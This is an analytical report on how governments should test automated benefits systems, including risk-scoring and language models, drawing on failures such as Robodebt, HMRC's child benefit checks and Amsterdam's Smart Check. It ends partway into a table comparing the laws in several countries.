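Even software that calculates correctly can produce the wrong payment if a claimant enters the wrong figure. If a form asks "How much did you earn?", some people will enter their take-home pay and others their pay before tax. In a trial, a researcher watches claimants fill in the form using their own payslips, then asks them what they think a decision letter requires them to do.

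The questions a benefits system asks need testing as well as its arithmetic. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues describe how Nina Olson, then the US National Taxpayer Advocate, ran four invented taxpayers through several tax programs for 2005. Some qualified for relief after Hurricane Katrina, but several programs had no questions about it, so a real person in the same position would have missed the relief.

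Small trials can find common problems. If 20 per cent of claimants would misunderstand a question, a trial with 14 randomly chosen claimants has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a problem that affects 5 per cent, the trial needs 59 people to have the same chance. The agency should recruit extra people who have trouble reading, use a screen reader or have no reliable internet access, since a random sample may include very few of them.

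Staff should try the system with a realistic workload that includes planted errors. The agency can measure how many of the errors staff catch and how long each correction takes. It should also count the phone calls and paper forms that the trial produces, because a small error in estimating that work can become a large backlog when the system runs nationwide.

The main weakness of these trials is that volunteers open their letters and pay attention. People who have moved, are ill or are afraid of official letters are unlikely to take part. The agency can estimate how many people won't reply by sending a few hundred randomly chosen claimants a real request for information, with no penalty for ignoring it.

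### Staged launch

The agency should release the system to a small group only after all these tests, because this stage does affect people. It should have money and staff ready to correct their payments. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, a first stage of 1,000 people harms about 10, compared with 10,000 in a full launch to a million.

Amanda Renteria, who runs the American non-profit Code for America, told Axios that states should try new systems in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. This is sensible, but one county may have few students, seasonal workers or people who cross a border to work. If the agency can run two systems in the same offices, a random national sample with extra people from small groups would be more informative.

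The agency should write down its stopping limits before launch, when nobody has a result to defend. Suppose the old process refuses 5 per cent of claims. Among 1,000 similar claims, the agency should expect about 50 refusals, and chance alone would produce 70 or more less than once in 200 times. The agency could therefore decide to stop new refusals and investigate if the count reaches 70. If the new system had doubled the refusal rate, there would be around 100 refusals, and the count would almost certainly reach that limit.

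Reaching the limit is a reason to pause, but it doesn't prove there is a fault, because the extra refusals might be correct. Even when the count is normal, the system could be refusing the wrong 50 people. Two experts can re-decide 50 refusals in about 75 hours, so checking every refusal is practical at this stage, but it would be impossible after a national launch.

Organisations sometimes stop after disappointing results. *Automating public services* (Dent, 2024) reports that Hackney Council in London halted a pilot that used data to identify families at risk, because the data was not good enough. Bristol dropped a system that scored benefit claims for fraud risk because it saved staff less time than expected. Other councils abandoned similar systems that had wrongly rated applicants as high risk and delayed their support. Councils already have reasons to measure savings, so the written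 limits should also cover harm to claimants, such as wrongful refusals and late payments.

A staged launch can also test whether a system achieves its purpose. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) describes how Los Angeles County piloted a model that identifies people at risk of losing their homes, then expanded the programme with a randomised trial. The paper reports much less homelessness among people who received help than among a matched group who did not, though a matched comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

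Each stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear. A wrong payment may show up within a fortnight, but a false debt might not appear until the agency receives the year's tax records. If the system reviews each claim once a year, the first group should go through a complete review before anyone else joins.

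## Would testing have stopped the systems that failed?

An inexpensive test would have exposed the fault in most of the known failures, but testing can protect claimants only if someone acts on the results. In several of these cases, officials had evidence of the fault before launch and went ahead anyway.

### Five failures and the tests that would have shown them

| System | Cheapest revealing test | Result from a sound system | Result that shows the fault |
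|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Give someone on benefit a job that ended before the claim began, with a tax record that covers the whole year | No debt | A debt of $5,525 under the invented benefit |
| Universal Credit | Move one payday by a day, across the end of an assessment period | Almost the same total for the year | £120.96 less on Danielle Johnson's wages |
| Arkansas home care | Change one answer to describe a worse condition, such as an amputated foot instead of a foot problem | The same hours or more | Possibly fewer hours, because the form then records no foot problem |
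| UK child benefit | Look up 100 flagged families in payroll records | Very few in British jobs | About 22 in British jobs |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | When Parliament amends the law, trace each changed word to a step in the software | A step at which an officer decides whether to cancel | No such step |

A tester could still miss the Robodebt fault by using records with exact employment dates, because those dates would prevent the false debt. The test works only with the vague records that employers actually sent.

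The Universal Credit test needs a tolerance, because moving a payday can slightly change the total in any benefit with monthly periods. A tester might ignore differences of less than £10 a year, but Johnson's much larger loss would still make the test fail. Because the software followed the regulations, that failure would be a reason to change the regulations.

In Arkansas, testing the rule that greater need must not lead to fewer hours would have missed one of the software's mistakes. The software did not account for diabetes problems, so adding them to an assessment would have left the hours unchanged, which passes the test. To catch that mistake, a tester needs sample cases with the correct category worked out from the algorithm's instructions. Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who invented the algorithm, found that the state's software had put one claimant in too mild a category,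 according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016).

The child benefit test is the easiest of the five. Payroll records later cleared 5,327 of the 23,794 families, or 22 per cent. If someone had looked up 20 families at random, they would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one in a British job.

Tests based on the old law would have missed the fault in the Targeted Compliance Framework. After the law was amended, they would have passed the unlawful cancellation and failed software that correctly waited for an officer's decision.

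### What Australian officials knew before Robodebt

Human Services ran something close to a replay test in 2014. It compared averaged debts with the amounts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes another document, from December 2014, which recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent. Officials had listed this figure among the assumptions accompanying the draft budget proposal, so they may have seen it as a costing detail.

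The figure also makes the method look more accurate than it was, because overstated and understated debts partly cancel out. If averaging turns two correct debts of $1,000 into debts of $1,800 and $460, the total rises by only 13 per cent, but one person's bill is $800 too high.

In July 2014, a lawyer at Human Services raised concerns about accuracy and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Jason Ryman, a director developing the proposal, wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". A colleague later recalled a consensus that internal reviews and appeals would correct inaccurate debts, which left the people who received the bills to find the mistakes.

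David Mason, a policy official at Social Services, advised in November that the method did not follow the law, adding that "we can't see how such decisions could be defended in a tribunal or court". Two of his colleagues had attended meetings about the idea in October. One told the anti-corruption commission that she had found it laughable, and the other that it was so bad he wanted to swear. Neither told Human Services, whose staff seem to have left the meetings encouraged. Social Services did not send its objections in writing until 20 January 2015.

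Human Services had asked its own lawyers three questions that month, but none was about whether averaging was lawful, and the lawyers answered only what they were asked. A checklist with the December draft was marked "yes" for whether anyone had assessed the legal risk and "no" for whether the plan required legislation. The anti-corruption commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about the draft or the checklist.

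Some staff who worked on the proposal also had doubts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, was uneasy about putting it forward with no testing with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". By testing, she meant consultation rather than running cases through software. Ryman shared her reservations but felt he had no time.

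The pilots came too late to inform the decision. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March 2015, and the first pilot began in April, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report. Staff did the 2015 reviews by hand, so the pilots could show how many people would respond (about 40 per cent) but not whether people could use the online system.

Nobody properly evaluated the pilot or the manual programme before the national launch in September 2016, according to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times. Human Services also launched the online screens without testing them on users. It had planned to do that testing in 2017.

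A proper evaluation would have taken a few people who did not respond, asked their employers for their fortnightly pay records, and compared the debts calculated from those records with the averaged ones. If 95 per cent of averaged debts are wrong, the chance that three picked at random would all be right is about 1 in 8,000.

Some staff noticed the problem without an evaluation. Macdonald reports that in early 2016, months before the online launch, compliance officer Colleen Taylor warned her supervisor that staff were being asked "to ignore evidence that no debt exists".

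The checks that followed the public criticism were little better. In January 2017 the government's Digital Transformation Agency had four days for its review instead of four weeks, and it asked that nobody present its work as an endorsement. Data61, part of the national science agency, then studied error rates, but the data it was given contained a mistake. Serena Wilson of Social Services misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April that the scheme was consistent with the law. A department can cite a bad check when people complain, so a bad check can do more harm than having none.

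### How HMRC changed a process that it had tested

HMRC piloted its child benefit checks, as required by the law that gave it access to the travel records. It sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries between March and December 2024 and found 61 per cent of those families ineligible. HMRC estimated that the full scheme would prevent £14 of fraud and error for every £1 spent.

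HMRC took the 61 per cent as support for stopping payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. But it also meant that about 1,400 entitled families had lost their payments until they could prove their case. The pilot was good evidence that travel records helped find ineligible families, but much weaker evidence that HMRC was treating the other families acceptably.

HMRC then launched a different process. At a workshop in May 2025, staff working on the scheme decided to move the payroll check from the start of an enquiry to the end. They also decided to replace a six-page letter with the 14-page form for people who had travelled to most European countries, and nobody tested the new form.

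Treasury minister Tomlinson told Parliament that HMRC had removed the payroll check to streamline the process (*Child Benefit*, 2026). HMRC told the National Audit Office that it removed the check because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

In another change, made by accident, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of the 12 months it had searched for the pilot. HMRC did not notice until after the launch, because the share of claimants with a match was about the same as before. Checking the date of the oldest trip in the file would have revealed the difference.

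HMRC already had the pilot results it needed to predict what would happen without the payroll check. In the pilot, the check had removed 12 per cent of the matches. At that rate, nearly 2,900 of the 23,794 families would lose their payments even though HMRC's records suggested they were working in Britain. This estimate would have been too low, but it should still have made someone reconsider dropping the check.

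The pilot might also have revealed the problem in Northern Ireland. If families there made up the same share of enquiries as they did later, the pilot included more than 120 of them, which is probably enough to show an unusually high error rate if someone separates the results by region.

No one outside the team had to approve the changes. The scheme had no single senior official in charge, and HMRC did not carry out a formal risk assessment. A government board had reviewed the pilot, but it was mainly responsible for the data sharing. HMRC did not tell the board about the planned changes before the wider data sharing got final approval in July 2025. The board later said it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a full launch.

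The launch began slowly enough to serve as another test. HMRC opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks. If it had paused there and checked payroll records, it would have found roughly 450 families with British jobs. Stopping then would have kept about 13,000 entitled families from losing their payments in the following weeks.

HMRC had set no limit at which it would pause the enquiries. It was monitoring ineligible claims and the losses it had prevented, but it did not directly measure how the enquiries affected claimants. In mid-October, as calls increased, it realised that it had to act, but in the week of 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week.

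### What Arkansas could have calculated

Arkansas probably had the data for a replay test. The state had used the same assessment tool since 2013 to decide who qualified for care, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*, so it should have had up to three years of assessment answers when it added the algorithm in January 2016. It could have run the algorithm on those answers and compared the results with the hours that nurses had set. According to the claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, the state never projected the size of the cuts.

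Part of the projection did not need a computer. Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the algorithm limited most people to fewer than 40 hours a week, with more for those who, for example, relied on a breathing machine. An earlier programme had allowed up to 48. Anyone receiving 48 hours who had no such special need would therefore lose more than eight hours a week, however carefully the nurse filled in the form.

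The programme served about 8,800 people, according to Arkansas Online's *Judge* (2018). De Liban says about half of them lost hours, in KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*. If he is right, a random sample of ten files would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one cut. The people who sued over how the state adopted the algorithm said they had lost an average of 43 per cent of their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). That figure is probably higher than the average for everyone, since people with large cuts have more reason to sue.

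If officials had seen a projection, they would have had to explain why someone like Tammy Dobbs, whose condition had not improved, should lose 24 hours of care a week. The projection would not have settled whether the cuts were right. Federal officials had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool, and the state could argue that some nurses had been too generous.

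The state might not have acted on the result. In 2015, legislators had already questioned its payments for a similar assessment system that did not work. In May 2018, a judge had to order the state twice in just over a week to stop using the algorithm. It changed its assessment tool again in 2019, and De Liban says that more than 2,000 people lost their place in the programme within a few months, even though the qualifying criteria had not changed.

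### Is this only hindsight?

A test for a known fault is easy to design. Before launch, testers face thousands of possible faults and don't know which are real. The five tests above look cheap partly because the table leaves out the other tests an agency would have run without finding anything.

This objection is fair, but it hardly applies to the three cases above. Officials in Australia had calculated how far averaged debts differed from correct ones. HMRC had designed its payroll check to avoid bothering entitled families, and knew how many matches the check removed. Arkansas only had to compare people's new hours with their old ones, an obvious step before changing them.

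The objection is stronger for the other two systems. To find Johnson's problem, a tester would have had to think of someone whose payday falls near the end of an assessment period, out of many possible combinations of dates. For the Targeted Compliance Framework, two agencies discussed the amended wording and still missed what it meant.

General testing habits reduce the need to foresee specific failures. A tester who always tries dates just before and after a boundary will find Johnson's problem without having thought about Good Friday. An agency that reviews the affected tests after every amendment does not have to guess which word will matter.

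These habits cost more than the one useful test would alone, but an agency can still afford them. If it writes 200 tests, and each takes a lawyer and a software tester four hours each, the work comes to 1,600 hours, or $160,000 at $100 an hour. That money is well spent even if 199 of the tests find nothing, as long as the other one prevents a small fraction of what Robodebt cost.

False alarms are a more serious problem. The payday test would fail for many benefits with monthly periods, sometimes over trivial amounts, and staff who see failures every week may start to dismiss them. Researchers could measure how much hindsight matters by giving the original law and specification to testers who have never heard of the scheme, then counting how many of the known faults their tests expose and how many false alarms they raise.

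### Who can refuse a launch?

Ordinary testing would have found faults where the right answer was already clear. These include the conditions that Arkansas's software miscoded, the wrong range of dates in HMRC's travel records, and the wages that Robodebt's online system counted twice. Programmers and managers could have corrected all of them without legal advice.

Other faults were in the rules. To find them, someone had to know that Australian law assessed income by the fortnight, or that "may" required an officer to make a second decision. In Universal Credit, a tester could have shown how much Johnson would lose, but only a lawyer could advise whether the regulations allowed an adjustment.

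Legal advice is not enough if ministers never see it. Three months before the Cabinet committee approved Robodebt, Social Services had correct advice from government lawyers, who doubted that the method was legal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. The second requirement is probably more useful, because the Robodebt draft already had a box about legislation, and someone had marked it "no". If the advice had been attached, ministers could have seen the lawyers' doubts.

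Someone also needs the power to refuse a launch even when the government is counting on the savings. Agencies sometimes refuse, as Amsterdam did when it abandoned a fraud risk model after a pilot. At HMRC, no senior official was responsible for approving or refusing the move from the pilot to the full scheme.

That power has to cover changes made after a pilot, because HMRC's good results came from a process it no longer used. Approval could lapse whenever someone changes the checks, the data, the letters or the kind of staff who do the work. Small corrections could get new approval within a day, but removing a safeguard would require a new trial.

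HMRC's second attempt was closer to this. In February 2026 its Operational Excellence Directorate, which works on improving customer service, had to confirm that the scheme was ready before it could restart. HMRC then opened only 50 enquiries a week, checked the quality of every case and made follow-up calls to claimants. It doubled the weekly number of enquiries in late April. Marks writes that HMRC kept the numbers low until it was assured that the improvements were working, and that it has since moved the scheme into normal operation.

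At 50 enquiries a week, however, HMRC would need about nine years to open as many as it did in three months of 2025, and some families who had left the country would keep collecting child benefit in the meantime. Whoever can hold back a launch should therefore also decide in advance which results would justify expanding it.

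## Do the same checks work for risk scores and language models?

HMRC launched its child benefit checks without deciding what result would make it stop. Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model trained on past cases to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and its developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the model's bias. They ran many of the tests that a rule-based system needs, but some of those tests reveal less about a model that has learned from past cases.

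### What changes when software learns from past cases

A lawyer can check a rule such as "reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar above $150" against the statute. Smart Check combined 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file, into a risk score, which a lawyer could not check this way because no statute sets out how much an extra address should add. A lawyer could still advise whether the city was allowed to use the number of addresses.

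Replay tests have a different weakness, because they compare the model's results with decisions made by the same officials whose judgements trained it. Suppose 30 in every 100 investigated applications contain a serious error, whatever the applicant's nationality, but investigators record 40 when the applicants are foreign. The model learns to flag foreign applicants more often. When the agency replays old cases, the ten extra flags count as correct because they match the records. Two experts who decided the cases afresh, without seeing the applicant's nationality, could expose the problem.

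The records also cover only people the agency chose to investigate, so it has to check a random sample of everyone else to learn how many errors it misses.

A learned model can get worse after launch even if nobody changes it. The invented benefit rule will still pay $400 on earnings of $350 next year, but a model fitted to last year's applicants may do worse when rents rise, the application form changes or different people start to apply. The agency therefore has to keep measuring errors for as long as it uses the model.

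### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The magazine investigated the city's welfare AI project with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters the code and ran their tests on its own data.

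The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year, with up to 125 people spared debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

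The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a machine-learning model that lets staff see how much each fact raised or lowered a score. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

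It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
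| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but by the last it treated Dutch applicants worse. This is possible because

share of a group wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

For non-Dutch applicants, 53.0% × 33.3% gives 17.7%. If a model wrongly flags anyone and flags two groups at different rates, it cannot equalise both the share of each group wrongly flagged and the share of each group's flags that are wrong. A more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another.

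Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall equally on every group. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14 per cent more often than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

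### Correcting the bias for one group

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants' cases that had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants' cases that had not, and less weight to the others. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate.

But Lighthouse Reports found that the original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the correction had made this difference larger. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

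In an invented example of how this can happen, half of 2,000 correct applications come from Dutch applicants. Nationality is not an input to the model, so retraining can change only the weight on other facts. Suppose retraining lowers the weight on a recent change of address, which is more common among non-Dutch applicants, and raises the weight on an earlier benefit claim, which is especially common among Dutch parents.

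| Applicants | Correct applications | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch parents | 200 | 40 | 80 |
| Other Dutch applicants | 800 | 60 | 70 |
| Non-Dutch parents | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Other non-Dutch applicants | 800 | 160 | 110 |

Before the correction, the model wrongly flags 100 Dutch and 200 non-Dutch applicants. Afterwards it wrongly flags 150 of each, so it passes a fairness test on nationality. But the share of parents it wrongly flags rises from 20 to 30 per cent, while the share for everyone else falls from 13.75 to 11.25 per cent.

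Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, similarly warned it that a model that treated migrants fairly overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain areas. Testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impossible. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 groups, so 1,600 applications would average only 50 per group. If the model wrongly flagged 8 of the 50 applications in one group, the true rate of wrong flags for that group could be anywhere from about 8 to 29 per cent.

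The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project most strongly. Its comments led the city to use fewer facts and to drop age. In March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project, and the city went ahead.

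### The live pilot

The Municipality of Amsterdam wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, that the model could identify better than staff which applications deserved investigation. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the entry, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. If it flagged one, an enforcement officer checked whether the case was worth investigating, a colleague investigated it, and an official from another department made the final decision.

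The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold of 0.56 was too low, since investigation-worthy cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has found an equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

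Some of the gap between women and men could be due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men, 22 per cent more would mean about 146 women wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one in 12 such pilots. If the model made twice as many wrong flags, with the same percentage gap, chance would be a poor explanation.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model but accepted that the city could not say definitely that the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

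The city was reasonable to stop, since the model had achieved neither of its aims. But it could have learned this without exposing anyone to an investigation, by doing another parallel run on new applications after it corrected the model. Instead it moved to a pilot with real consequences, even though its earlier results came from a version of the model it no longer used. HMRC's pilot results were out of date in the same way, because HMRC had since changed the process.

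Ending the pilot did not make the city's decisions fair either, because it returned screening to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to Pulitzer Center. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A false flag from such a system would lead to an unnecessary offer of help.

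### Britain's trial on Universal Credit claims

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to check in its Targeted Case Reviews. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reports that these reviews began in 2022 and will continue until 2031. The government has also planned similar checks of Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports that the DWP reviews more than a million Universal Credit awards each year, and that claimants have 14 days to supply evidence or risk losing their benefit.

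According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, DWP says the model only helps select cases and staff will always make the decisions. It also says that the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, and that it must keep some of the model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

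In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, and with what results for different groups. The minister Lilian Greenwood replied that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That statement is compatible with the trial, because DWP describes a Targeted Case Review as a check on accuracy. The distinction matters little to a claimant who has two weeks to find old documents. Greenwood's answer also included none of the figures the MP had requested.

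The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that claimants don't learn why DWP selected them and that past data could carry old biases into the model. It also says only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. At a million reviews a year, about 790,000 would find no payment error. Jed Meers, a member of the group, points to the weeks of stress people go through to prove their payments were correct. He and two colleagues interviewed 22 claimants for a study of the reviews (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026, in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*). That is enough interviews to learn what a review can be like, but too few to show how often each problem occurs.

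The 21 per cent figure covers the whole review programme, so it does not measure the new model's accuracy. It could even be a reason to try a model, since better selection would mean fewer reviews of people who have done nothing wrong. To show an improvement, DWP would have to compare the error rate among claims the model selects with the rates among claims chosen at random and claims chosen by its existing method, then publish all three.

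### What the earlier fairness analyses found

The same researchers say that DWP's previous tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and non-UK nationals. Since 2021, DWP has used another machine-learning model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to new claimants awaiting their first payment. Its February 2024 analysis of that model found differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP removed details from the published version, so readers could not tell whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly selected, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

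DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fuller assessment covering the year to March 2025, shows the direction of each difference. In the table, 1 means a group has the same rate as its comparison group, and a referral counts as correct if staff then refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
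| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

These figures support the researchers' claim about older people and non-UK nationals, but not their claim about disabled people. The model referred people who reported an illness much less often than people who didn't, although staff confirmed a smaller share of those referrals. DWP warns that a reported illness is not the same as a disability in law.

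The result in the row for non-UK nationals also depends on the choice of measure. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, which looks fair. The model would fail by Amsterdam's measure, because the share of non-UK nationals it wrongly referred was about 2.3 times the share of UK nationals. DWP argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high referral rate doesn't mean that a group commits more fraud. Honest members of the group still face the extra checks. DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

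In August 2026 the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported that it was assured, based on confidential information from DWP, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. If that was also true in 2024-25, the difference came from other facts more common among non-UK nationals. Amsterdam also found that leaving a characteristic out of a model does not prevent bias.

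DWP could not test for differences by sex or race because too few of the people the model rated high-risk had answered DWP's equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". An agency could pay a sample of volunteer claimants to answer such questions and keep their answers separate from their claims.

DWP says the model finds fraud about three times as often as random selection. If 3 per cent of requests were fraudulent, about 9 per cent of the model's referrals would be correct. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model has directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost.

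Wrong referrals do less harm here than in many other systems. The median delay for people whom the model referred and staff then approved was one day. Staff don't see the risk score or know that a referral came from the model, and they also receive some requests that it rated low-risk. This makes automation bias less likely, and the low-risk requests let DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses. Using the same design for Targeted Case Reviews would be sensible, but a false flag there can mean weeks of collecting evidence, so DWP would need a much lower rate of false flags to justify the same kind of model.

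### Language models in American benefits offices

American states are starting to use language models at several points in a claim. Axios reports that some are introducing chatbots to answer questions about who qualifies for Medicaid. Florida lawmakers' 2027 budget includes an AI system to check eligibility for SNAP, the food benefit. New Hampshire is using Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims.

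Under President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill, Medicaid and SNAP will have stricter work requirements in 2027, and recipients will have to prove more often that they still qualify. If an agency with a million recipients moves from yearly to half-yearly checks, it will have a million more to process each year. Allison Buffett of the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, told Axios that states are giving some of this work to AI instead of staff. The new rules also pose a problem for language models, because much of the text they learned from will describe the old ones.

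A chatbot can do harm even if it doesn't decide claims. If it wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, they may never apply, so there is no refusal for them to appeal or an auditor to find. The agency should therefore record conversations and have experts check a random sample, plus extra conversations in which the chatbot discouraged someone from applying.

Few published studies measure how accurately current models apply benefits rules, so a state that wants an accuracy figure will probably have to produce its own. In a related study, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) followed families' progress in the case notes of a Canadian child welfare agency, using Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and a program that groups texts by topic. The tools could help staff notice progress or gaps in their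 work, but they missed developments that only a trained social worker's judgement would pick up, and staff most wanted help with those cases.

The tests of models that write tax programs are also only indirect evidence, because Florida could not use a good score on tax law to work out how often a model gets SNAP wrong.

### Four extra tests for language models

**Repeated runs.** A language model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If it gets a question wrong 5 per cent of the time, a tester who asks once will probably see a correct answer. Asking 59 times gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, by the same calculation as for rare faults. Testers still need a variety of cases, because running 30 cases ten times each produces 300 answers but covers only 30 situations. Consistent answers may also be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake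 every time.

**Reworded inputs.** Under the invented benefit, "I earn $350 a fortnight", "I get $175 every week" and "two jobs, 200 and 150 a fortnight" should all lead to a payment of $400. Testers should add spelling mistakes, other languages and leading questions such as "I can't get this if I work, can I?" They should also change facts that affect the payment, because a chatbot that tells everyone to contact the office would pass every rewording test. For example, the answer should change when earnings rise from $350 to $1,350.

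If a language model cites a rule, a computer can check whether the rule exists and was in force on the relevant date. A lawyer then has to check, in a sample of answers, whether the rule supports the conclusion, since a model can cite a real rule that is irrelevant to the case.

**Retesting at each update.** The model's supplier may replace it with a new version, and an average score can hide what has changed. Suppose the old version gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 960. The new version might have corrected 40 old errors and made 30 new ones, perhaps all in disabled claimants' cases. The agency should compare the versions case by case, and its contract should let it keep the old version until the new one has passed.

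None of these tests requires access to the model's inner workings, which developers often treat as trade secrets. For systems that read documents, testers also need payslips with blurred figures and missing dates. The model should flag a missing date, and it fails the test if it fills in a likely one instead.

### Drafting the rules or deciding the cases

An agency can use a language model to decide each case, or to draft a program that people test before it decides anything.

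A model that decides 20,000 cases a week and gets 99 per cent of them right makes about 200 wrong decisions a week. These errors may have little in common, and correcting one doesn't prevent the next. If the agency instead uses the same model once, to write a program for the invented benefit, the program might set the free allowance at $100 instead of $150. That mistake could harm many more people than the scattered errors, but one boundary test can expose it before launch, and one correction fixes it for everybody.

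Drafting is therefore the safer use if the agency tests the draft properly. A person should supply the expected answers, so that the tests don't repeat the model's misreadings. Lawyers can also compare the draft with the statute, which they can't do with a model that decides cases directly.

A program of fixed rules cannot read a photographed payslip, so some agencies will want a language model for that step. The model could extract the wage and the dates, and the claimant could confirm them before fixed rules calculate the payment. A claimant who earned $350 is likely to notice if the screen shows $530, but much less likely to notice if a model has misread the law.

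## What does the law now require, and is it enough?

Most of the tests described so far are good practice, but many agencies could legally skip them. The EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Finland have rules on automated decisions, while Australia and New Zealand are still working on theirs. The rules differ most in whether they cover rule-based systems, which caused most of the documented harm, and in whether anyone outside the agency can enforce them.

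The table shows the law as of October 2026. Courts in all of these countries can stop an unlawful system, so the last column lists only powers other than the courts'.

| Rules | Testing before launch | Human review | Power to stop a system |
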